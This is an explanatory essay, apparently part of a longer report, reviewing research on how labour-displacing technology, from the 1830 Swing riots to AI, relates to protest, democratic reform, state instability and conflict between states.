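English farm labourers could earn up to half of their winter income by threshing, which meant beating the harvested crop with a flail, a jointed stick, to loosen the grain from its husks. A horse-powered threshing machine allowed each worker to do about five times as much, and a water-powered one about ten times as much. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) found that the machines raised unemployment in winter but not in summer.

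In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to riot. The riots spread to 45 counties and became the largest wave of unrest in English history, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. The riots take their name from "Captain Swing", the imaginary figure whose signature appeared on threatening letters to farmers and landowners.

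Caprettini and Voth searched almost 119,000 issues of 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned the machines, often because a farm that had one was for sale. They added the machines listed in agricultural surveys, then compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of the parishes with a recorded machine and in 13.6 per cent of the others.

This comparison might be misleading. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared riots, which would hide part of the effect, or something else might have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with heavy soil had fewer machines and fewer Swing riots, although they had about as much unrest as other parishes before 1830.

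A parish with only heavy soil had 0.033 fewer recorded machines and 0.214 fewer riots than a similar parish with no heavy soil, a ratio of about 6.5 riots per machine. That is too high to take literally, because the average parish's 0.062 recorded machines would then account for 0.40 riots, more than the actual average of 0.31.

The likely explanation is that most of the machines did not appear in the newspaper advertisements. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had appeared in the advertisements. If the records were equally incomplete everywhere, the true effect would be about 0.7 riots per machine. The finding that machines caused riots is much better supported than any estimate of how many they caused.

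Machines were only one cause among several. Almost three-quarters of the parishes with a recorded machine had no riot. Voth compared the riots to a wildfire when he spoke to the American Economic Association, saying that someone will always throw a match, so the question is why the forest was dry. The harvest had been poor, and landowners had enclosed the common land where many labourers once kept a cow or a few sheep.

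In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town, where a labourer could more easily find another job, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the rest. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land. These two results don't use the soil method, and Caprettini and Voth call them suggestive.

### From riots to the Reform Act

The government sent in the army, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, although only 19 people were hanged. The state never came close to losing control of the country, but the riots helped to change how Britain chose its government.

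At most 3 per cent of the English population could vote in 1830. Some constituencies had fewer than a dozen voters, while Manchester and Birmingham had no member of parliament of their own. The Whigs, one of the two main parties, wanted to give seats to the growing cities and votes to more property owners. They took office in November 1830, and their reform bill passed a vote in the House of Commons the next March by 302 to 301. The prime minister, Earl Grey, knew that such a narrow majority would not get the bill past the House of Lords, so he asked the king for an election, which was in effect a referendum on reform.

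Most of the riots fell between that election and the previous one, which made it possible to measure their effect on voters. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. Each additional riot raised the share of seats won by the Whigs and their Radical allies by 0.47 percentage points. Riots between 50 and 75 kilometres away had no clear effect. The pattern of riots also did not match the results of the 1830 election, as it would have if labourers had rioted in places that already favoured reform.

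The reformers' average share of seats rose from 42.9 per cent in 1830 to 56.6 per cent in 1831. On Aidt and Franck's main estimate, the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1 per cent. They describe this as about half of the increase, though 5.2 points out of 13.7 is closer to two-fifths. Their other methods give estimates two to five times as large, so the riots could account for the whole increase.

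The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain why voters chose reform over harsher policing or higher wages for the labourers. They describe a commitment problem like the one between rival states. A ruling class can promise better treatment during unrest, but it has little reason to keep the promise once the unrest ends, whereas a right to vote is harder to take back.

However, the labourers who rioted did not get the vote. The Reform Act of 1832 extended it to tenants and householders with property above a certain value, who could have organised a revolution. This roughly doubled the electorate, to between 4 and 6 per cent of the population. Aidt and Franck suggest that voters hoped a limited reform would separate the poor from the radical politicians who might lead them.

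The Swing riots were also not enough to pass the Act. The Lords rejected the bill in the autumn of 1831, and Grey resigned the following May. Riots then broke out in the industrial towns, with some support from middle-class reform groups such as the Birmingham Political Union. The king gave way and promised to create enough new lords to pass the bill. Aidt and Franck's figures cover only the 1831 election, so they don't measure how much these later riots mattered.

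In July 1830, during the same summer that the Swing riots began, King Charles X of France restricted the press and reduced the number of voters, and a revolution in Paris overthrew him within days. The news made reform seem more urgent to the British elite. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats of revolution also led to reform elsewhere in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa. Unrest could therefore lead to reform or revolution, depending partly on whether rulers made concessions in time.

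The rioters may also have succeeded in slowing the spread of new technology. A 2017 version of *Rage Against the Machines* claimed that technology adoption and the number of patents grew more slowly for decades in the areas that had riots. The main text of the 2020 article doesn't repeat this claim, which therefore deserves less weight than the finding about machines and riots.

### Electricity and strikes in Sweden

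Workers may also protest because a new technology has strengthened their position. In Sweden, the share of parishes connected to an electricity grid rose from less than 5 per cent in 1906 to more than 40 per cent ten years later. *More Power to the People* (Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo, 2021) uses this expansion to study strikes in 2,470 parishes.

Prosperous places might have both adopted electricity early and had more strikes, so Molinder and colleagues concentrated on 192 parishes between two large hydroelectric plants, at Olidan and Älvkarleby. The state built a line to join the plants, and these parishes got electricity largely because of their location. They had not been significantly more prone to strikes beforehand.

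Connection to the electricity line increased the number of strikes by about 11 per cent and the number of strikers by about 42 per cent. Most of the additional strikes were for higher wages. Strikes of this type rose by almost 10 per cent, while strikes against layoffs or pay cuts rose by only about 3 per cent. Strikes were most common in sectors that needed more workers, and the new jobs were mainly for people with low or medium skills. Electricity had given these workers more bargaining power. It may also have made strikes more damaging to employers, because a strike now left expensive machines idle.

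Strike counts leave out some of the workers who lost out from electrification. Electric motors replaced unskilled workers most clearly on large farms, but Swedish farm labourers had no lasting national union until 1918. Molinder and colleagues also point out that workers whose jobs are about to disappear are in a poor position to win a strike. The Swedish workers who lost out may have been angry but unable to do much about it, unlike the English labourers who burned haystacks in 1830.

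Workers have already protested over AI both to resist job losses and to claim a share of the profits. In 2023 Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for 148 days, partly because they feared that studios would replace them with AI, and won limits on its use to write scripts. In 2025 workers at SK Hynix, a South Korean company that makes memory chips for AI, used the boom to negotiate a larger share of the profits. Counting every AI-related dispute as resistance to job losses would misclassify the South Korean case.

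### Robots and the vote

In rich democracies, people who lose out to technology can vote against the government instead of rioting. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015, when factories were installing many industrial robots.

One study measured each person's exposure to automation by estimating what job they would probably have had before the robots came, and combining this with how easily a machine could do that job and how quickly the country was adopting robots. It did not use people's current jobs, because a welder who had lost his job to a robot and become a taxi driver would then seem unaffected. People who were more exposed were more likely to support radical-right parties, even after allowing for their views on immigration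 and other causes of such support.

An earlier working paper by Anelli and his coauthors describes the change in attitudes behind these votes. People more exposed to robots were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and felt less able to influence politics. This could lead to worse unrest, since people who have given up on elections may turn to other means. But the study measured attitudes and votes rather than unrest, and these governments remained in control throughout.

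Stanig suspects that the decline of trade unions helps explain why the protest vote went to the radical right, according to PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*. His team planned to test this with union membership data. In an article from Bocconi University, Colantone gives a reason for optimism. Competition from imports caused whole industrial districts to decline, but firms that adopt robots tend to succeed, so governments could tax those firms to help the people who lose out.

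### Budget cuts and unrest

Evidence on public spending suggests such help could matter a great deal. Ponticelli and Voth (2020), in *Austerity and anarchy*, counted demonstrations, riots, general strikes, assassinations and attempted revolutions in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. Countries averaged fewer than 1.4 such incidents a year when public spending rose as a share of GDP, 2.7 when governments cut spending by more than 3 per cent of GDP, and about four when they cut it by 5 per cent or more. Moderate cuts made no visible difference.

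Governments often cut spending during recessions, and recessions might themselves cause unrest. But the link between cuts and unrest remained after Ponticelli and Voth allowed for economic growth, and large cuts mattered more than a deep recession. For a country of ten million people whose economy was shrinking by 2 per cent a year, raising the cuts from 1 to 10 per cent of GDP increased the predicted number of incidents from 0.1 to 1. If the cuts stayed at 1 per cent but the economy shrank by 10 per cent, the number rose only to 0.27. Ponticelli and Voth also used cuts in neighbouring countries to predict a government's own cuts, since governments tend to copy their neighbours, and reached a similar result.

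Tax increases had little effect on unrest, which matters for a government losing revenue, like Borland's. In the earlier tax examples, before any economic growth, Borland lost revenue worth about 2 per cent of national income when the wage share fell to 45 per cent, and 7.5 per cent when it fell to 10 per cent. If the European pattern held, Borland could probably cut spending by 2 per cent of national income without more unrest, but cutting 7.5 per cent in one year would put it among the countries with about four incidents a year. Spreading the cuts over ten years, or taxing AI profits instead, would be much safer.

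This calculation may not hold for Borland, because past tax increases were smaller than the ones it might need and the owners of AI could resist higher taxes in ways that ordinary taxpayers could not. Austerity also mainly increased demonstrations, riots and strikes. It had much less effect on assassinations and attempted coups, so the European figures give little reason to expect that budget cuts alone would bring down a state.

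Ponticelli and Voth found the link between budget cuts and unrest only in democracies. Autocracies may prevent people from protesting, or their newspapers may not report protests. The unrest figures come from *The New York Times*, which may also miss small protests in countries that interest its readers less. People in an autocracy may therefore be discontented even when the figures show little unrest.

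### Jobs and protest since ChatGPT

Research published in 2025 found no general loss of jobs to AI. The Budget Lab at Yale University compared the mix of occupations in the United States before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and found no discernible disruption after 33 months. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations that AI was likely to affect, including accounting and software development. Chatbots saved many of them time but had almost no effect on their pay or hours.

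*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, used payroll records from millions of American workers. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations had not seen a similar decline. Rising interest rates and overhiring by technology companies may explain part of the difference, although the researchers tried to rule this out by comparing workers within the same firm.

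Both findings can be true. If these young workers made up 2 per cent of the workforce, losing 13 per cent of their jobs would reduce total employment by only about a quarter of 1 per cent. A graduating class would notice the loss, but it is easy to miss in national statistics. The research also predates the more capable AI agents of 2026.

Public worry about AI taking jobs is much more widespread than measurable job losses. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 64 per cent of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39 per cent of AI experts. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that August, 71 per cent of Americans said they were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Neither poll measured how many people would protest about job losses.

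The most organised opposition has been to data centres. Data Center Watch, a research project run by an AI security company, found that local opposition had helped block $18 billion of American projects and delay another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. Residents mostly objected to noise, water use and higher electricity bills rather than lost jobs. They often succeeded through ordinary politics. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data centre after residents packed its meetings.

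Some people have used violence or threatened it. In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco burned a driverless Waymo taxi, and protesters in Los Angeles burned several more in June 2025. The Los Angeles protests were against immigration raids, so the cars may have been convenient targets rather than the cause of the anger. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees to stay inside its San Francisco offices because of a reported threat from a man previously associated with the protest group Stop AI. None of these incidents killed anyone or threatened the state's control.

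Warnings about AI's effects go much further than the events recorded so far. In May 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, had warned in January 2024 that AI could worsen inequality and increase social tensions. Both have access to good information, and Amodei's warning is specific enough to test by 2030, but he also promotes his company's product when he describes how many people it could replace. These forecasts are a reason to prepare for unrest, but they are not evidence that it has begun.

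### Speed, breadth and displaced professionals

Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786, and farmers adopted it more quickly after 1810, but the riots did not come until 1830, after a poor harvest. The lack of mass unrest in the first few years after ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence that none will come. A recession might contribute to unrest over AI as the poor harvest did to the riots of 1830.

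AI could also replace workers much faster than earlier machines did. If careers last 40 years and an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age, 2.5 per cent of them retire each year. If employers stop hiring, the occupation can shrink by half over 20 years without layoffs. If it shrinks by half in four years, 10 per cent of the workers retire and 40 per cent lose their jobs. Caprettini and Voth note that the replacement of telephone operators and secretaries was relatively gradual and affected a small part of the workforce. Threshing, by contrast, was the main winter work of the largest group of workers in most English counties.

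The number of occupations affected may matter as much as the speed. Labourers near a manufacturing town rioted less, probably because they could find work there. A laid-off programmer could similarly move into accounting if firms are hiring, but not if AI is replacing accountants at the same time. However, threshing machines created hardly any skilled jobs, while many later technologies have increased demand for skilled workers. The Swedish case suggests that AI could lead to more strikes but less desperation if it creates enough jobs for the people it displaces.

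Professionals would bring different resources to a protest. They have savings, know the law and often live near the centres of government and the media. They might use these advantages to get help through lawsuits, lobbying and elections instead of rioting. They could also lead other people who had lost their jobs, as elite competition theory expects and British voters feared in 1831. The riots of May 1832 had middle-class support and helped to make the king give way within weeks, whereas the farm labourers' protests had mostly led to prison sentences and transportation to Australia.

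Skilled workers can still lose a dispute over new technology. In 1986 Rupert Murdoch moved his British newspapers to a new plant at Wapping in east London, where journalists could typeset their own articles by computer. He dismissed more than 5,000 striking print workers, who were well paid and had one of the strongest unions in the country. They picketed the plant for about a year, and police made more than 1,200 arrests, but the printers did not get their jobs back. The dispute affected one industry and never endangered the government. Several such disputes at once would be harder to police, especially if the government had also cut spending.

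News of protests now travels faster too. The Swing riots spread along the main roads as travellers brought word of them. Aidt and Franck measured distance from the first riots in days of walking. Ponticelli and Voth found that budget cuts led to more unrest in countries with more telephones. Social media may strengthen this effect, although it also helps governments find the organisers.

Jedlička thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause conflict before the job losses begin, just as a rumour of failure can bring down a healthy bank if enough depositors believe it. The screenwriters went on strike over what studios might do with AI, not because it had already replaced them. Unemployment benefits would do less to prevent mass protests over expected job losses than over actual ones, since most of the protesters would still have jobs.

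He also criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He expects people to resist, and their resistance could slow AI down, much as the Swing riots may have slowed the spread of machinery. But English landowners could go back to threshing by hand without weakening the country against France. A government that feared a rival's progress in AI would find it much harder to make a similar concession.

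## Which states break down, and how AI could change their risk

In the summer of 1830, a few days of fighting in Paris brought down the French king, while the British state survived months of riots and reformed itself. Many factors could explain the difference. To find out which of them matter in general, researchers have to compare many states that broke down with similar states that didn't.

### A model with four predictors

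Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010) made this comparison for the Political Instability Task Force in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*. Jack Goldstone, the lead author, developed the theory that Turchin turned into a stress index. The team listed 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003, including civil wars, mass killings by governments and adverse regime changes, so the list is much broader than domestic breakdown.

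Medical researchers often study heart attacks by comparing patients with similar people who stayed healthy. Goldstone and colleagues did the same with countries. For each episode they picked at random three stable countries from the same region, then compared all four as they had been two years before the trouble began. They tried a large number of variables and kept only those that improved the forecast. Four remained:

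- **Regime type** was the strongest predictor. Full autocracies had the lowest odds of instability, and full democracies were not clearly worse. The odds were 37 times as high in partial democracies with factionalism, where rival blocs pursue their own interests and refuse to compromise. Venezuela in the early 2000s is an example.
- **Infant mortality** mattered in both rich and poor regions. A country with a higher rate than three-quarters of the others had nearly seven times the odds of a country with a lower rate than three-quarters of them.
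- **Conflict in neighbouring states** raised the odds 22 times if at least four neighbours had major civil or ethnic conflicts. This estimate is very imprecise, because only 11 episodes began in such countries.
- **State-led discrimination** against a minority roughly doubled the odds of instability and tripled the odds of civil war.

Recession, public debt, inflation, inequality and ethnic diversity did not improve the model's forecasts once it included these four predictors. Debt is part of Turchin's index, so this result counts against using the index for short-term forecasts. Debt could still matter over a longer period, for example by setting a country's leaders against each other. Goldstone and colleagues argue that a united and competent government can defeat almost any rebellion, and that the danger comes when the elite divides.

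The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the measure of factionalism already includes some political violence, so the model might be using violence to predict violence. When Goldstone and colleagues tested this by adding separate measures of protest and violence, the effect of regime type hardly changed.

### Why most warnings are false

The model correctly classified just over 80 per cent of the unstable cases and just over 80 per cent of the stable ones. Because instability is rare, that level of accuracy still produces many false alarms.

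In a hypothetical set of 1,000 country-years (each is one country observed for one year), 20 lead to instability. A model that classifies 80 per cent of both stable and unstable cases correctly would identify 16 of the 20, but it would also raise false alarms for 196 of the 980 stable cases. Only 16 of its 212 warnings, or about 7.5 per cent, would be correct. Even if it wrongly flagged just 2 per cent of the stable cases, more than half of its warnings would be false.

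The real figures are close to this. Goldstone and colleagues forecast each year from 1995 to 2004 using only data from earlier years, and issued a warning for the riskiest fifth of countries. They correctly warned of 18 of the 21 episodes of instability but also raised 233 false alarms, so 7 per cent of the warnings were correct. Instability followed in only 0.3 per cent of the cases without a warning. The model was therefore useful for choosing which countries to watch, but it poorly predicted which of them would become unstable.

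*The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) found that the accuracy of Goldstone's model peaked in 1995–2004, the decade his team had tested it on, and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings of 2011, which struck autocracies, explain only part of the decline. The paper concludes that the causes of instability change over time. AI might change them again, so the model's four predictors are better for identifying how AI could matter than for calculating a country's risk.

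### Income and the survival of democracy

Goldstone's team found that income per head added nothing to their forecast, but it does help to explain which democracies survive. *Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi, 1997) studied 135 countries between about 1950 and 1990 and found that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina in 1975, when income per head there was $6,055 in 1985 dollars, or roughly $18,000 today. Thirty-two democracies spent a combined 736 years above that level.

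Poor democracies were fragile, especially when their economies stopped growing. Przeworski and Limongi's counts show how often a democracy fell in the year after growth or decline:

| Income per head (1985 dollars) | After a year without growth | After a year of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,000 | 12 of 107 (11%) | 11 of 210 (5%) |
| 2,001 to 6,000 | 6 of 120 (5%) | 9 of 434 (2%) |
| Above 6,000 | 1 of 136 (under 1%) | 0 of 604 |

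The single case in the bottom row is Argentina.

One possible explanation is that a group that loses an election has less reason to fight for a dictatorship in a rich country than to accept the result. The winner of the fight would gain less than in a poor country, because extra income matters less to people who already have plenty. The damage would also take longer to repair. Przeworski and Limongi find this explanation plausible but hard to prove.

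Rich democracies may still face a small risk of falling, even though none fell in the 736 country-years on record. If each had a 0.4 per cent chance of falling every year, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no falls in that record. With 40 rich democracies in the world, a 0.4 per cent annual risk would mean about one fall every six years. Democracies can also erode without a coup. In 2020 the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research body that rates political systems, stopped classifying Hungary as a democracy, although it was much richer than Argentina had been in 1975. The Hungarian state kept its ability to govern throughout.

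Later researchers mostly challenged Przeworski and Limongi's other claim, that economic growth does not turn dictatorships into democracies. Boix and Stokes (2003) disputed it, and Epstein and O'Halloran's *Democratic Transitions* found that growth does make this change more likely when partial democracies are treated as a separate category. The link between income and democracy also varies by place and period. *Level of Development and Democracy* found that income predicted democracy much less well in Latin America than elsewhere. *Democracy, Development and the International System* found that income alone correctly predicts whether a country was a democracy in 91 per cent of cases before the First World War, but in only 76 per cent after the Second.

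### Lost income and civil war

Civil wars are more common in poor countries, but this doesn't show that losing income causes them, because war also makes countries poor and bad government could cause both. *Economic Shocks and Conflict* (Bazzi and Blattman, 2014) avoided this problem by studying changes in the world prices of countries' exports. A small country can't set the world price of coffee or copper, so a fall in the price is close to an experiment in which the country suddenly loses income.

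Economists had theorized that higher prices might encourage rebellion by making the state more valuable to capture, or discourage it by giving the government more money to fight rebels or giving ordinary people better alternatives to joining them. Bazzi and Blattman found that price changes did not affect whether new conflicts began, even when the changes were large and the country was already at high risk. Higher prices seemed to make existing wars shorter and less deadly, though this evidence is weak. In a 2011 version of the paper, Bazzi and Blattman also found little effect on coups, and suspected that errors and a preference for publishing positive results had distorted earlier research.

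Their finding depends partly on method, because calculations that keep each country's mix of exports fixed over time do link falling prices to new civil wars in sub-Saharan Africa. The type of export may matter too. Aaron Rudkin and others reviewed many such studies and found, according to PoliSciData's summary, that conflict becomes more likely when prices rise for oil or for minerals that people can easily dig up and sell.

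A country that loses export income to AI may therefore not slide into civil war, and the loss may be more dangerous for a government already fighting one. But commodity prices usually recover. If AI permanently replaced an export industry, people couldn't wait out the loss, and nobody has tested how a permanent loss affects the risk of conflict.

### Rich democracies with deep factional division

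In a rich democracy, AI is most likely to raise the risk by making politics more factional. The other predictors have less scope to change. Infant mortality is low, and the United States has only two neighbours, so it cannot have four at war.

Goldstone and colleagues counted every member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, as a full democracy, but the Polity project, whose ratings they used, moved the United States just below its democracy threshold at the end of 2020 and back above it in 2021. In their model, a partial democracy with factionalism has about 14 times the odds of instability of a full democracy. For illustration, if a full democracy had a 0.05 per cent chance of instability each year, becoming a factional partial democracy would raise it to about 0.7 per cent, or about 7 per cent over ten years. The result might well be authoritarian rule rather than domestic breakdown.

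AI could make politics more factional by taking jobs or by spreading disinformation. Anelli and colleagues found that workers exposed to robots were more likely to support the radical right. That could add to factionalism if the radical right's supporters and opponents stopped accepting each other's victories. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, by Kristina Kempkey, Seán Boddy and Catherine Ge-Wang, cites research finding that false stories on social media increase polarisation and domestic terrorism. That research isn't about generative AI, which makes such stories cheaper to produce. No one has yet measured well how much AI has changed factionalism in any country.

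High income should protect these democracies, and AI may make them richer. But Przeworski and Limongi's income threshold might offer less protection to a democracy that came to live mainly off AI profits. They left out six countries that got at least half of their income from oil, and such a democracy would resemble those countries. A faction that seized its data centres might gain much more than one that seized an economy of shops and offices.

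### China

Goldstone and colleagues classify China as a full autocracy, the group with the lowest odds of instability. If AI helped the Communist Party avoid sharing power, China would stay in that group. Beraja and colleagues found that facial recognition reduced local unrest, which is the best evidence that AI could help in this way. If AI instead caused job losses that pushed the Party to allow limited competition for power, China could become a partial autocracy, with six times the odds of instability.

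A recession alone might do less damage in China than in a poor democracy. Przeworski and Limongi found that dictatorships gave way to democracy in 2.6 per cent of cases after a year without growth and 1.8 per cent after a year with growth. However, their data included only 30 country-years of dictatorships about as rich as China is today, and one of those ended in a transition, which is too few to estimate the risk for China.

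AI could directly affect state-led discrimination, one of the model's predictors, because surveillance makes it easier to single out a minority. China already uses AI surveillance on the Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The model only includes whether severe discrimination exists, and China's treatment of the Uyghurs would probably count already, so more surveillance wouldn't change the country's score. In practice, more surveillance might make people angrier but also make it harder for them to organise.

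Conflict could also spread to China from its neighbours. It borders 14 countries, including Myanmar, where rebel groups control large areas. Cheap AI-guided drones could help rebels in several of these countries at once. But a large state with a strong army is probably less vulnerable to conflict in neighbouring countries than a small one.

China's low score shouldn't make us too confident that it will stay stable. Goldstone and colleagues list three episodes of instability in China, beginning in 1956, 1966 and 1988, and the Arab uprisings also took place in autocracies.

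### Poorer states that depend on others

Poorer countries usually have higher infant mortality and more neighbours at war, so the same shock may be more dangerous there. Some also depend on foreign customers, employers or protectors, and could lose them because of AI.

Customers are the most exposed. In the Philippines, call centres and other outsourced services employed about 1.8 million people in 2024 and brought in roughly 8 per cent of GDP. If AI eliminated half of this work over five years, the direct loss would be 4 per cent of GDP, or less than one percentage point of growth a year, in an economy that has recently grown by 4 to 6 per cent. Shops and landlords near the call centres would also lose business, but the economy might keep growing. The Philippines falls roughly in the middle row of Przeworski and Limongi's table, where a year without growth raised the risk to democracy from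 2 to 5 per cent. The industry was still growing in 2024, so these losses remain a forecast.

Call-centre workers also differ from the workers in studies of commodity prices. They are often young graduates in large cities, and may be more likely to protest than to join a rural rebellion. Bazzi and Blattman's results provide little evidence about protest.

Remittances, the money migrants send home, are worth more than a quarter of GDP in Nepal and more than two-fifths in Tajikistan. Many of these migrants build houses, clean, drive or look after people, and chatbots can't do that work. AI is more likely to reduce remittances through self-driving vehicles and better robots, or through a recession in the countries where the migrants work. There seems to be no evidence yet that AI has reduced remittances.

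Weak states that rely on a foreign protector can lose it quickly. Three military governments in Africa's Sahel region expelled French troops and turned to Russian paramilitaries. Armenia relied on Russia, which was busy in Ukraine when Azerbaijan attacked the disputed region of Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023. AI did not cause either change, but Kempkey and colleagues argue that cheap drones and autonomous weapons let a new protector take over with far fewer soldiers, so such changes could become more frequent. A great power preoccupied with an AI race might also neglect its weaker partners, much as Russia neglected Armenia.

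Armed groups are learning to use drones. Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020 and 260 in the first half of 2023. So far, according to Kempkey and colleagues, human skill at using drones has spread, rather than knowledge of AI. If AI made that skill unnecessary, more groups could challenge weak governments, which would also raise the risk to neighbouring states.

AI might also strengthen weak states. In a 2025 study of Nairobi clinics, in which OpenAI took part, medical staff who used an AI model made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors. Better care could lower infant mortality, but infant mortality probably predicts instability because it reflects poverty and weak public services. Lowering it without improving anything else might leave the state as fragile as before.

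Better administration would probably help more. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that AI could improve record-keeping and reduce corruption. They also warn that a government worn down by a long war might use AI to replace officials and commanders, leaving too few people to notice or correct its mistakes. They consider both possibilities speculative.

### How smaller conflicts could affect the great powers

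A war in a weak state could still matter to the United States and China. Kempkey and colleagues describe three ways in which smaller conflicts could make a great-power war more likely. They use a British government scale for their confidence ratings, on which "likely" means about 55 to 75 per cent, but their lower rating, "somewhat likely", is not on that scale. Both ratings apply only to whether the risk will rise, and the rise could be small.

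The most direct path is for great powers to support opposite sides in a local war and end up fighting each other. Kempkey and colleagues think it "somewhat likely" that this path will raise the risk. Their examples include the South China Sea, where the United States has a treaty to defend the Philippines, and Sudan, where at least six foreign states have supplied the warring sides.

The obvious objection is that dozens of Cold War proxy wars never led to direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues reply that the crises were dangerous but the two governments managed them well. In a hypothetical example, 40 proxy wars each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a serious confrontation, and diplomats defuse 95 per cent of confrontations. The expected number of great-power wars is 40 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.2, so there would probably be none. If AI-generated disinformation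 and faster weapons meant that diplomats defused only 80 per cent, the expected number would rise to 0.8.

The same record is also consistent with proxy wars never having been very dangerous. Kempkey and colleagues cite 1,152 fairly serious false alarms in American early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984 as evidence of danger, but they don't show that proxy wars caused the alarms. Proxies can even reduce the danger, since a government that denies involvement can back down more easily. AI might also improve early warning.

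Smaller conflicts could worsen relations between great powers even if none of them escalated. States might change protectors, fake videos might make it harder to know who started a crisis, and collapsed governments might be replaced by personalist rulers, who start more disputes according to Weeks's research. Kempkey and colleagues think these effects are somewhat likely to make great-power relations less stable in the near term, and likely to do so as AI improves. Tools that verify where a video came from could limit the damage.

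Small wars also let countries test weapons. Ukraine uses AI to scan drone footage and finds about 12,000 Russian targets a week, while China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange lessons and equipment from the war. Kempkey and colleagues are nearly certain that such conflicts speed up the development and spread of military AI. They are much less sure that this makes a great-power war more likely, and say any increase may be modest. In Ukraine, cheap drones inflict very heavy losses on large armoured attacks. If AI weapons have the same effect, they could make great powers less willing to attack each other.

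## Whether domestic breakdown and war cause each other

War and domestic breakdown form a single crisis only if one helps cause the other or a third event causes both. Political scientists have tested these possibilities, but mostly on states much weaker than the United States and China.

### Wars fought for support at home

According to diversionary theory, leaders in trouble at home start conflicts abroad to win back support. People often rally behind their government when the country faces an enemy, and the conflict gives the leader an excuse to arrest opponents. The theory would also explain why two states might fight when a bargain would be better for both. A president who hopes a war will keep him in office may prefer it to the bargain if the war is worth more to him than what the country would lose by fighting.

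The usual example is Argentina in 1982. Its military junta faced a shrinking economy and annual inflation of more than 100 per cent. On 30 March, police broke up a large trade-union demonstration in Buenos Aires. Three days later, Argentine troops seized the Falkland Islands, a British territory that Argentina claims, and crowds came out to cheer. Britain recaptured the islands in June after about 900 people had died, and the junta gave up power the next year.

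The timing fits the theory, but the junta had begun planning the invasion months before the demonstration. It brought the date forward after a dispute with Britain over the island of South Georgia. Taylor Fravel's *The Limits of Diversion* (2010) examined Argentina's invasion and Turkey's 1974 invasion of Cyprus because diversion should be easy to find in both cases. It found little evidence that discontent at home explained either invasion.

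Statistical studies disagree too. The political scientist Graeme Davies found in 2002 that states with domestic strife were more likely to start disputes with other states. But in *Domestic Political Vulnerability and International Disputes* (1997), Brett Ashley Leeds and David Davis found no consistent link between a government's economic or electoral troubles and its disputes abroad in 18 rich democracies. Rivals may notice when a leader needs a foreign conflict to distract from trouble at home, and avoid giving cause for one. Leaders could then be tempted to start such conflicts quite often but rarely get the chance.

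### Why weak leaders may avoid war

A leader in trouble at home also has good reasons to stay out of a war. The army may be busy fighting rebels, and a defeat could bring down a government that would otherwise have survived. In *Peace through Insecurity* (2003), Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans found that leaders became less likely to start an international crisis as their risk of losing office rose.

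Their later book, *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), argues that the way a leader would lose office matters. Suppose a president has a 20 per cent chance of staying in power if he keeps the peace and a 40 per cent chance if he starts a war. Power is worth 1 to him, a comfortable retirement 0.5, and prison or death 0.

- If he can retire in comfort after an election defeat but would go to prison after losing a war, peace is worth 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6 and war only 0.4. He keeps the peace.
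- If his enemies will kill him whenever he loses power, peace is worth 0.2 and war 0.4. He fights.

On this reasoning, an unpopular president in a rich democracy is less dangerous than a dictator who expects a violent coup.

Domestic weakness can make a government more willing to compromise with some countries, but it may still fight others. Fravel's *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005) found that China had offered compromises in 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949, often while the government faced unrest in border regions. After the Tibetan revolt of 1959, it settled its borders with Burma and Nepal, whose help it wanted in controlling Tibet. But in 1962, soon after the revolt and a catastrophic famine, China also fought a war with India.

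### Civil wars that draw in other states

There is much better evidence that civil wars lead to conflict with other states. *Fighting at Home, Fighting Abroad* (Gleditsch, Salehyan and Schultz, 2008) examined pairs of states that were neighbours or included a major power, and checked each year after 1945 for new militarised disputes, which range from threats to wars. Using the Correlates of War list of civil wars, it found that a dispute began in 4.3 per cent of the years when at least one of the two states had a civil war and in 2.1 per cent of the others. Two other lists gave similar results.

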